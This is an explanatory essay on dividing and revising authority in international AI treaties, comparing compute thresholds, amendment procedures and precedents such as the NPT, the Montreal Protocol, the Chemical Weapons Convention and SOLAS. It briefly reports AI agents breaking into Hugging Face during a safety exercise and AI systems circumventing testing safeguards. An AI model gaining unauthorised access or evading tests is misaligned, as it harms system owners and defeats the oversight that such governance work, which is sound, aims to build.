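# Revising International Treaties That Divide Authority over AI as Capabilities Change

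## What a treaty would divide, and why the division goes out of date

An international treaty on artificial intelligence could settle who may build the most capable systems, who may forbid them and who inspects the builders. No such treaty appears to be in force for frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several, but under all of them governments would apply rules negotiated for one year's AI to the AI of later years.

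Suppose thirty states agree to ban the training of any AI model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure how much computation goes into a model. They set up an inspectorate to look for larger training runs. Three years later, a company in one of these states trains a model with a twentieth of that computation, and the model finds and exploits flaws in hospital networks without human help, as the states had feared the banned models would. The company has broken no rule, and the inspectors have no right to enter its data centre because their mandate covers only runs above the limit. Most governments now want a lower limit, but the company's own government does not, because the current one protects its lead.

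### What there is to divide

An allocation of authority is a binding rule on whether states, a common body, or both may make particular decisions about AI development. It covers the right to develop AI, the power to set limits, and the power to inspect and enforce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023, which differ on all three.

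A treaty can leave the right to develop AI with states and their companies, give it to a common body, or deny it to everyone. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty combines all three. National developers may train models below 10²³ FLOP, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may train models between that threshold and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody may train larger ones. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors set no numerical thresholds. They would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint laboratory and ban those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. That last clause is a relaxation condition, a stated condition that loosens the treaty's limits once it is met.

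Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the member states set the limits and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Domestic lawmakers have tended to give this power to an agency instead. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given it to the state's Government Operations Agency. Inspection and enforcement could go to a different body, such as the international network of AI safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues propose. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and the network would have authority to pause development when they judged the risk unacceptable.

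Once a treaty is in force, its parties can change a numerical threshold, as when the thirty states move theirs from 10²⁵ to 10²³. They can also change a body's powers, for instance by letting inspectors demand the records of smaller runs, or change who sits on the body and how votes are counted. In a tiered scheme such as Bilge's, changing the threshold also shifts authority, even though it looks like an easy, technical change. Lowering the 10²³ threshold tenfold would transfer a whole class of models from national companies to the joint laboratory without altering the treaty's provisions on powers.

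### How capability change strains the division

Some of the difficulty is common to new technologies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025) describes it as the Collingridge dilemma: regulators who act early do not yet know a technology's effects, while those who wait find that the habits and investments formed around it have become hard to change. A treaty's division of authority over AI goes out of date for four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

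Compute is only a stand-in for danger. It is attractive because more training compute tends to bring more capability, and because compute depends on chips, physical goods that come from a concentrated supply chain and that inspectors can find and count. But engineers keep learning to get the same result from less computation. Suppose efficiency triples every year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP at signing then takes 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, three years later, and a training run just under a 10²⁵ threshold achieves what would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing. At that rate, the effective threshold triples between annual reviews. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would limit the increase between revisions to about a fifth.

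Drafters also disagree about the starting threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, it ranges from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference. Sceptics such as Sara Hooker add that the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature, so it could weaken for unforeseen reasons.

A new number would fix that kind of drift, but it would not help when progress comes by a route that the definitions leave out. Researchers already dispute whether a threshold should count only the main training run, or also the later training that refines a model and the inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses each time it runs. If developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, a limit on training alone misses the gain. A limit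 on the size of training runs also does not restrict how many copies of a finished model may work together. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster.

A treaty could regulate models by what they can do instead of how developers made them. A capability clause would stay current longer than a numerical threshold, but it would give a government many grounds to dispute a finding that its own company's model had crossed the line. PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold, though it concedes that they are hard to predict. Capabilities are also hard to measure once a model is built. Rewording a test question can shift a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has stated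 that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti notes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove a model dangerous.

A treaty's division of authority could also go out of date because the balance between the parties changes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a November 2026 interview in which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China's chip industry was "probably many years behind" and that Chinese buyers were ordering few American chips while they built up their own supply. A treaty signed under those conditions would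 reflect the American lead in its voting rules or in the right to develop AI. If the gap closed, China would have good reason to ask for a larger share of authority, and the United States would have good reason to refuse. Adjusting a threshold would not resolve a dispute over votes. Inspection would also become harder, because chips are easiest to count while few firms make them.

States' beliefs about the stakes can also change, even when their relative positions have not. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had that effect on some governments. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI said the break-in had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. By September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was listing "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential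 threats, while Donald Trump called the technology "almost completely good". A state that signed a light treaty may want a ban after a disaster, and one that signed a ban may want to withdraw if five years pass without a disaster. Changes in belief are probably the hardest kind of strain to draft for, since the parties may come to disagree about whether the treaty's purpose still makes sense.

### The legal means of change

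An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's text, made under the treaty's own procedure or under the general law of treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the main statement of that general law. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Under articles 39 and 40, which apply unless the treaty has a different rule, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, every party has the right to take part in the negotiation, and the amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. In the example above, twenty-nine states could lower the line among themselves, but the thirtieth, the one with the model, would still be bound by the line at 10²⁵.

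Drafters who expect frequent changes can put the provisions likely to change in an annex, which is a list or technical schedule attached to the treaty. The parties can often alter an annex more easily than the main text. Some treaties also use tacit acceptance, under which a change to the annex binds every party that does not object by a deadline. This puts the burden of acting on parties that oppose a change, whereas the Vienna Convention puts it on those that want one.

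Delegation goes further, because states grant a separate body the power to decide or act for them. In the example, the inspectorate might lower the line itself. Under pooling, states keep the decision but make it jointly, by a rule that lets a majority outvote the rest, as ministers in the Council of the European Union do on many subjects. A treaty can combine the two by having a delegated body propose a new limit and the states adopt it by a pooled vote. With either delegation or pooling, a state accepts in advance that it may be bound by a rule it opposes.

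Parties can change how a treaty applies by interpreting it differently, without amending the text. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters give the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and take account of the parties' later agreements and practice. If the thirty states had banned "training" above the line, they might agree that the word covers the refining stage as well as the main run. That would close one gap quickly, but the ban would still not cover a model that falls below the line under any method of counting.

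### What exists in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds all 27 member states, is the closest thing to a working allocation of authority over AI. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as having "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. The Act limits what companies may do in the EU market but does not constrain governments outside the EU. The European Commission can update the compute threshold without a new law.

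The only binding treaty on AI beyond the EU is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation. States that ratify it must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members; the Council's treaty office publishes the current count. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect because they cover national security uses and most activity by private companies, which build most frontier models.

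The exemptions came about because American negotiators, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, pressed for flexibility on the private sector. The Europeans gave way because the AI Act would bind their own companies in any case and a looser text might attract more members. Civil society groups warned that the result could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. Hoxtell considers the general, technology-neutral wording a strength because it can cover new developments. The wording does help, but the convention will stay current largely because it allocates so little authority. It has no compute threshold to revise and no common body that could stop a training run.

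A second group of governments wants to go further. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its signatories point to AI systems that have circumvented testing safeguards. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and they ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, according to the text reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Such an institution would share in setting limits and in inspection, but whether it could forbid anything is still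 open.

Twenty-two leaders endorsed the Call at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States or China. The text is not binding, names no technical thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety, a parallel appeal to industry by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has the same weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in November and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French group CeSIA objected that it lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

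The two leading AI powers have preferred to talk to each other. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The governments' separate accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next meeting. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next "by November", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", to meet "in November". Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that neither government had made clear which incidents would warrant a call or what each side would have to disclose. By mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the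 channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Tribune argues that the comparison with the Cold War hotline fails because Washington and Moscow both knew in 1963 what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas no shared definition of an AI incident exists. The objection has force, but the two powers ran their hotline for eight years before they agreed, in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, on which nuclear accidents each must report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He named an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country as an obvious candidate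 for reporting.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the presidents met again, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a less specific account from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

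VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. According to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions. He also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither AsiaOne's nor VOA's report on Shenzhen mentions a session of the dialogue itself. The presidents' next chance to put something in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

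## Changing the division only with the parties' consent

The most cautious response to an outdated division of authority is to leave it in force until the parties agree on a new one. The strictest form of amendment gives every government a veto. States have had good reasons to insist on this, though it seems perverse for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### Why states want a text that is hard to change

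A government that signs an AI treaty immediately gives something up, such as its companies' freedom to train larger models. In return, other states agree to restrain themselves, and the government will have to rely on that restraint for years. Suppose one of the thirty states in the earlier example has a promising AI industry and accepts the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a majority could later lower that limit to 10²³, or move all large training runs to a joint laboratory in another country, the state's competitors could change its obligations without its consent. It might stay out, or join only if the treaty required very little of it. With a veto over later changes, it can more safely accept a stricter treaty at the start.

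Amendments also usually need ratification, the act by which a state confirms that it accepts a text as binding, often after a vote in parliament. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text behind the Vienna Convention, explains that ratification gives governments time to reflect and to meet constitutional requirements at home. These reasons are especially strong when an amendment would let a foreign inspector halt work in a domestic data centre, since voters cannot take that power back by electing someone else.

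But the check is only as strong as each country's own law. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state that ratifies a treaty in breach of its constitution is still bound, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The International Law Commission noted that most governments that pleaded such a breach wanted to get out of the treaty for other reasons.

The remaining argument is that a treaty that is hard to amend is also hard to weaken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this argument for its own draft treaty. If an election or a company's lobbying turns one government against the limits, that government cannot loosen them alone. The paper notes that states have never amended the Outer Space Treaty or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.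 Instead, governments dealt with new space issues in new treaties and adapted the nuclear treaty through conferences every five years.

Requiring the parties' consent to any change works better for a prohibition stated in words than for a numerical limit. A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient, so a government that wants looser rules can get them by refusing to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues try to slow this loosening by also banning research into better training methods, but that ban requires much more intrusive verification.

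Requiring consent can also make limits last too long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers treaties that state no condition for ending their limits, so the limits last until every party consents to lift them. The paper rates this arrangement as middling for accuracy because unanimous consent is decent evidence that the danger has passed, but the limits may outlast the danger.

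### From proposal to entry into force

If a treaty has no amendment clause, the Vienna Convention's default rules apply. The state that wants a change notifies all the others, and they negotiate a new text. All the states involved must consent to adopt that text, unless they meet at an international conference, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. Each government then decides whether to ratify. A state that joins the treaty later is normally bound by the amended text in its dealings with the parties that ratified it, and by the original text in its dealings with the rest.

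Under Article 41, two or more parties may modify the treaty between themselves alone if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits such changes, they may still make them, provided that they don't affect the other parties' rights and duties or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. In an AI treaty, states could use this mostly to tighten limits. Two states could hardly permit each other larger training runs, because the other parties joined to prevent such runs.

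Most security treaties replace these defaults with stricter rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which has 191 parties, allocates authority by allowing five states to keep nuclear weapons and barring the others from acquiring them. Under its Article VIII, any party may propose an amendment. The governments that act as the treaty's depositaries circulate the proposal, and they must convene a conference if a third of the parties ask for one.

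An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when the proposal was circulated. A majority that includes the same states must then ratify the amendment, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. With 191 parties, an amendment needs 96 votes, and any of about 35 governments can block it alone. No amendment has yet been adopted.

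The European Union has gone further than any other group of states in letting majorities make law, but each member can still veto changes to its founding treaties. Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union sets out how members revise these treaties, including how they add to or reduce the Union's powers. Under the ordinary procedure, any member government, the European Parliament or the Commission may propose a change. The heads of government decide by simple majority whether to examine it, and they normally call a convention that includes members of national parliaments. All the governments must then agree on the text at a conference, and every member state must ratify it.

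Article 48 also has simplified procedures, which skip the convention and the conference but keep the vetoes. The heads of government can revise the part of the treaties on internal policies by unanimous decision, but all member states must still approve the change, and it may not increase the Union's powers. Another provision lets the heads of government move any subject except defence from unanimous to majority voting among ministers. They must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and any one national parliament can block the move within six months.

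EU governments let themselves be outvoted on much ordinary law, but each keeps a veto over changes to who holds which powers. This is probably the best evidence that defenders of consent have, because these are friendly states with a shared court and decades of practice. It would be odd to expect Washington and Beijing to be less cautious.

### Two revision clauses for one draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a strict AI treaty. The treaty would delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would keep any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s in facilities open to inspectors. No government has adopted the draft, and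 Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that the political will for it does not exist.

The draft exists in two versions that have similar technical rules but differ greatly on who may revise them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The annotations caution that the drafters are not well versed in international law. This version creates an agency with a conference of all parties and a fifteen-seat executive council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, and most council decisions need only a majority. In the version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the council initially consists of the United States and China, which must agree on every decision.

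Both versions have a quicker route for changing thresholds and technical definitions, including in emergencies. The revision clause covers the treaty's purposes and the rules on who decides.

Article XIV of MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty lets any party propose an amendment, which is considered if a third of the parties support doing so. The amendment then passes if every party accepts it, or if the executive council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. Any party can veto a change under either route, but under the second, silence counts as acceptance. The wording resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, where the 90-day rule covers only technical and administrative changes. Article XIV does not clearly limit the rule to such changes, so it could be read as also covering amendments to the main text.

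A government can notice and reject a bad proposal within 90 days, but its parliament may need longer to hold hearings and a vote. A careful government would then have to object to gain time, while a less careful one would be bound without having consulted its parliament.

Scher and colleagues let the executive council amend the treaty by consensus. The council must circulate a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the other parties may make recommendations, which the council need not adopt. According to the accompanying notes, major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the clause itself requires the support of two governments and no ratification. In the United States, where the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, an amendment could take effect without a vote in Congress unless American law required one before the country's representative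 agreed.

Such a clause is lawful, since the Vienna Convention's amendment rules are only defaults and a state that joins under it has consented in advance. But the state has consented to changes without knowing what they will be. If the two council members later rewrote the treaty's purposes, a third state could not stop them or keep the old terms. It could only withdraw, under conditions that include giving up its large chip clusters.

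### Whose consent counts

Scher and colleagues limit the council because each additional government that must agree makes the treaty slower to adapt. As an illustration, suppose each party accepts a given amendment with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Twenty parties then all accept with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, while both members of a two-party council accept with probability 0.95², or about 90%. To match that, each of the twenty would have to accept with a probability of about 99.5%.

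Tacit acceptance, which counts silence as acceptance, closes some of the gap but does nothing about determined opponents. If four-fifths of the failures to accept came from delay or inattention and one-fifth from real opposition, each party would let the amendment through with probability 0.99, and all twenty would do so about 82% of the time.

Treating governments' decisions as independent is unrealistic, though. Governments watch the same events, and an incident like the Hugging Face break-in can move many of them at once. They also bargain. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008, then accepted it in 2009 after the other governments had promised, among other things, that every member state would keep its seat on the European Commission. Such pressure and concessions make agreement among many parties more likely than the multiplication suggests. But a state that knows its consent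 is indispensable also has a reason to withhold it to seek concessions. If each of the twenty parties consented 95% of the time, they would all agree 95% of the time if their refusals overlapped completely, but might never agree if a different state objected each time.

A probability of 0.95 is also high for a council of two rivals, because many changes to an allocation of authority would help one at the other's expense. If the United States and China each accepted a typical amendment with probability 0.6, again independently, the council would succeed 36% of the time, about the same rate as twenty parties that each accept with probability 0.95. Limiting the veto to a few states helps only if those states are reasonably likely to agree.

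Another problem with the small council is that it makes the limits easier to loosen as well as to tighten. Suppose commercial pressure gives each government an even chance of favouring a weaker limit. Two governments would both favour it a quarter of the time, and all twenty about once in a million. The real difference would be much smaller, but in the same direction. Many of the twenty would have no frontier company to protect and little reason to relax anything. The claim Scher and colleagues make in their paper, that a demanding amendment rule protects the limits, therefore fits the website version better than the version in the paper.

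One possible solution is to let the council tighten the treaty alone but require every party's consent to loosen it. That should work for a simple ceiling on training. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a tiered scheme like Bilge's, where moving a class of models to a joint laboratory tightens the limits on companies and loosens those on the laboratory.

There are precedents for giving a few states' consent more weight. Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, an amendment can bind even parties that voted against it. It needs a majority of all parties, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia), the three states that negotiated the treaty. In 1991 a conference of the parties considered extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and it failed.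 The treaty gives the three negotiating states a veto but still lets the other parties vote, whereas the MIRI paper's proposal would give the others no vote.

Any fixed list of privileged states will go out of date. The NPT reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that tested a device before 1967, so no later nuclear power can acquire the veto that comes with that status. The council in the MIRI paper can admit new members, but presumably only if the existing ones agree to share their power.

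Some treaties tie a state's influence to a measure that changes over time. The IAEA's statute reserves some board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and board membership in turn brings a veto over NPT amendments. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, votes depend partly on each member's share of the timber market, and an amendment needs large majorities among both producing and consuming countries. An AI treaty could similarly distribute votes by each state's share of advanced chips. Votes would then follow the balance of power, but states could gain votes by acquiring the chips that the treaty exists to control.

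### The record of environmental treaties

Environmental treaties also have to keep up with changing science, and they offer more evidence on how consent rules perform. A survey of 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015 found amendment provisions in 335 of them, just under half. Some agreements had separate rules for their annexes or for particular articles, so the survey counted 491 procedures in total. It sorts these into four types, according to whether a single state can block an amendment and whether a state that opposes an amendment can avoid being bound by it.

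| Type | Who can block an amendment | What happens to a state that will not accept it | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Any party | The amendment fails for everyone | About a third | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Any party, but only when the text is adopted | The old rules still apply to it | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | Only a large enough minority | The old rules still apply to it | 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
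| Hard Majority | Only a large enough minority | It must leave or accept the new rules | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |

Treaties with no amendment clause were amended least, at an average of 0.10 amendments each. Even treaties with a Hard Veto clause were amended far more often. Some of that gap must reflect selection, since negotiators who expect to revise a treaty are more likely to write a clause. The Soft Majority type ranks highest partly because most procedures for amending annexes are of this type, and a change to an annex may only add one substance to a list. The number of amendments does not measure how much authority they moved.

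More than half of all procedures give each party a veto, and the survey shows no trend towards easier rules over time. Powerful states most wanted to control changes. Treaties that included the United States or Russia were more likely to have a Hard Veto clause. China's treaties leaned towards Soft Majority, partly because China mostly joins very large agreements, where such clauses are common. A treaty centred on the United States and China would have a small group of powerful states at its core, so the survey suggests it would be likely to have the strictest vetoes.

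Few rules let a majority bind a dissenting state outright. The survey found sixteen procedures that could force a state to either take on an obligation it had never accepted or leave the treaty. Most concern minor matters or states with little at stake. A few allow consequential changes, including the one in the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but no one had ever used them to amend a treaty.

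The compromise in the third row, in which a majority adopts a change and those that refuse keep their old duties, has worked most often, but it fragments the treaty. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, began with a list of twelve, and its parties have since added many more. When the researchers counted twenty additions, China had accepted eleven of them, India eight and Australia none. These countries belong to the same convention but must control different lists of chemicals.

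The survey proposes measuring such splits by counting pairs of states. A treaty among six states creates fifteen pairs. If one state refuses an amendment, the old text still governs five of them, and if two refuse, it governs nine. The thirty states in the AI treaty form 435 pairs. If twenty-nine lower the limit and one declines, the old limit still applies to 29 pairs, and the amendment governs the rest, about 93%.

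In chemical regulation that would be a success, because every country that stops using a toxin reduces the harm. For AI it would be nearly useless, because the state that declined is the one whose company trained the dangerous model. An AI treaty could let states without large data centres opt out and lose little effectiveness, but an opt-out for the few states with the most advanced developers would work much like a veto.

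## Letting a technical body update the rules

If all parties must consent to every change to a treaty, updating a compute threshold is as hard to agree on as changing the treaty's purpose. Drafters can avoid this by requiring unanimous consent only for changes to the treaty's aims, institutions and voting rules. A majority of the parties or a smaller technical body can then update the thresholds, definitions and testing methods in the annexes.

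### Why numbers need a different rule

A fixed limit on training compute gets looser as training becomes more efficient, even though no parliament has voted to loosen it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of roughly threefold efficiency gains each year, so leaving the limit alone would soon alter the bargain behind it. On this view, an official who lowers the limit in step with progress is carrying out the agreement, and a government would be changing the agreement by stopping her.

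Someone has to look at the evidence and decide how to change the limit, because progress is too uneven for the treaty to set a formula in advance, such as dividing the limit by three every year. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress, in one step. Much of the evidence, such as training code and inspectors' findings, would also be too sensitive to put before thirty parliaments.

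Sceptics can reply that governments call a change technical when they do not expect to lose by it, and in an AI treaty a government could lose a great deal if one digit changed. Existing treaties handle this risk in two ways. Some bind every party to the new rule but allow such changes only on a narrow subject, while others allow changes on a wider range of subjects but let a state refuse to be bound by them.

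### Binding everyone on a narrow subject

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change the limits on chemicals listed in its annexes through a procedure called adjustment. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs. According to the text published by METI, Japan's economy and trade ministry, the parties may then decide on further cuts or correct the figures for how much damage each chemical does.

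The secretariat must send any proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal. In the current text from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause on timing, under which the decision takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it, unless the parties choose another date.

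Under the older wording of the voting rule, also published by UNEP, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. The parties replaced this with the double majority in 1990. They needed a formal amendment to do so, because an adjustment can change the limits on the chemicals but not the rule for voting on those limits.

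The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure cannot add a chemical to the treaty's list. At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties used it to set earlier dates for ending production of chemicals already in the annexes, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that these adjustments bound all parties. At the same meeting, they adopted an amendment that added new chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide, but the amendment applied only to states that ratified it.

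If the thirty states in the earlier example had a similar rule, twenty of them could lower the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP and bind the state whose company trained the dangerous model. They could not use the rule to limit inference compute or to regulate a kind of AI that the treaty's list left out. For the quick procedure to cover such cases, drafters would have to write the list broadly at the start, which would make governments warier of signing.

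The parties to the Montreal Protocol have apparently never had to vote on an adjustment, because they reached consensus each time. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a powerful state would react if the others outvoted it. American courts might not enforce the result of such a vote. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the parties' decision on methyl bromide exemptions, partly because treating such decisions as domestic law would raise doubts about giving legislative power to an international body. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, but an AI treaty that relied on American courts to apply new thresholds would face the same doubts.

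The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a longer procedure. One of its annexes lists, in three schedules, the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Under Article XV, a state can propose either an amendment, which goes to a special conference, or a change to an annex. Changes to the list of chemicals are always handled as annex changes, and changes to the other annexes can be too if they are administrative or technical.

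A state that wants to change an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has sixty days to assess the consequences. The organisation's 41-member executive council then recommends that the parties accept or reject the change. If it recommends acceptance and no party objects within ninety days, the change binds all parties. If a party objects, the next conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft uses the same ninety-day period for its amendments but has no second stage, so a single rejection blocks an amendment.

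The second stage mattered the first time the parties changed the list. The decision text published by the Government of Canada refers to the 2018 nerve agent poisonings at Salisbury and Amesbury in England. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of such agents to the schedules, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made its own proposal. The council recommended both proposals. Russia then objected to one and Burundi to the other, according to CBW Events (2019), which reports on the convention's meetings. The conference adopted both in November 2019. The OPCW's head called it the first change of its kind in the convention's history, according to China Daily.

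Neither objection worked as a veto, and bargaining contributed as much to that outcome as the voting rule. Russia had revised its proposal before the conference, and the American and British delegations had welcomed the revision.

Even if the conference had failed, these nerve agents would have remained illegal as weapons. The convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed in the schedules. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. An AI treaty that worked this way would be less fragile than one that relied only on a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues try something similar. The first article of their proposed treaty bans the development of superintelligence by any means, and the second treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to develop it. Such a ban is harder to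 apply to AI because a company may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained it, whereas a chemist who makes a nerve agent usually knows what it is for.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also excludes the rules on challenge inspections from the quick procedure. In these inspections, inspectors visit any site at short notice because a party suspects a violation. The rules can change only by full amendment because states would let a majority decide which chemicals inspectors look for, but not how intrusive the inspections can be.

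### Covering more but letting states refuse

SOLAS, the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, sets standards for ships' construction, equipment and operation. Under its 1960 predecessor, an amendment needed the express acceptance of two-thirds of the parties, and several amendments never got it. The 1974 text introduced tacit acceptance for most of the technical annex. The International Maritime Organization circulates a proposed amendment six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. The committee, enlarged to include every party, can adopt the amendment by a vote of two-thirds of the parties present and voting.

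Governments then normally have two years to object, and never less than one. The amendment counts as accepted unless more than a third of them object or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance, but does not bind the states that objected. A government that accepts the amendment but needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year.

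The tonnage rule protects the states with the most to lose. An AI treaty could copy it by counting chips instead of tonnage, but a country that hosted half of the world's AI chips could then block any change alone. Objecting to a new shipping standard is also less attractive than objecting to an AI rule would be, because a ship that falls short of the standard may have trouble entering foreign ports or finding insurance, while a company can train and use a model without leaving its home country.

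SOLAS excludes its main articles and the first chapter of its annex from tacit acceptance. That chapter covers surveys, certificates and the right of port officials to inspect foreign ships, so changes to those inspection powers need express consent. But in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, governments used tacit acceptance to add a chapter on security, which let port states inspect, detain or expel ships on security grounds. These new enforcement powers took effect without ratification, though few governments seem to have minded.

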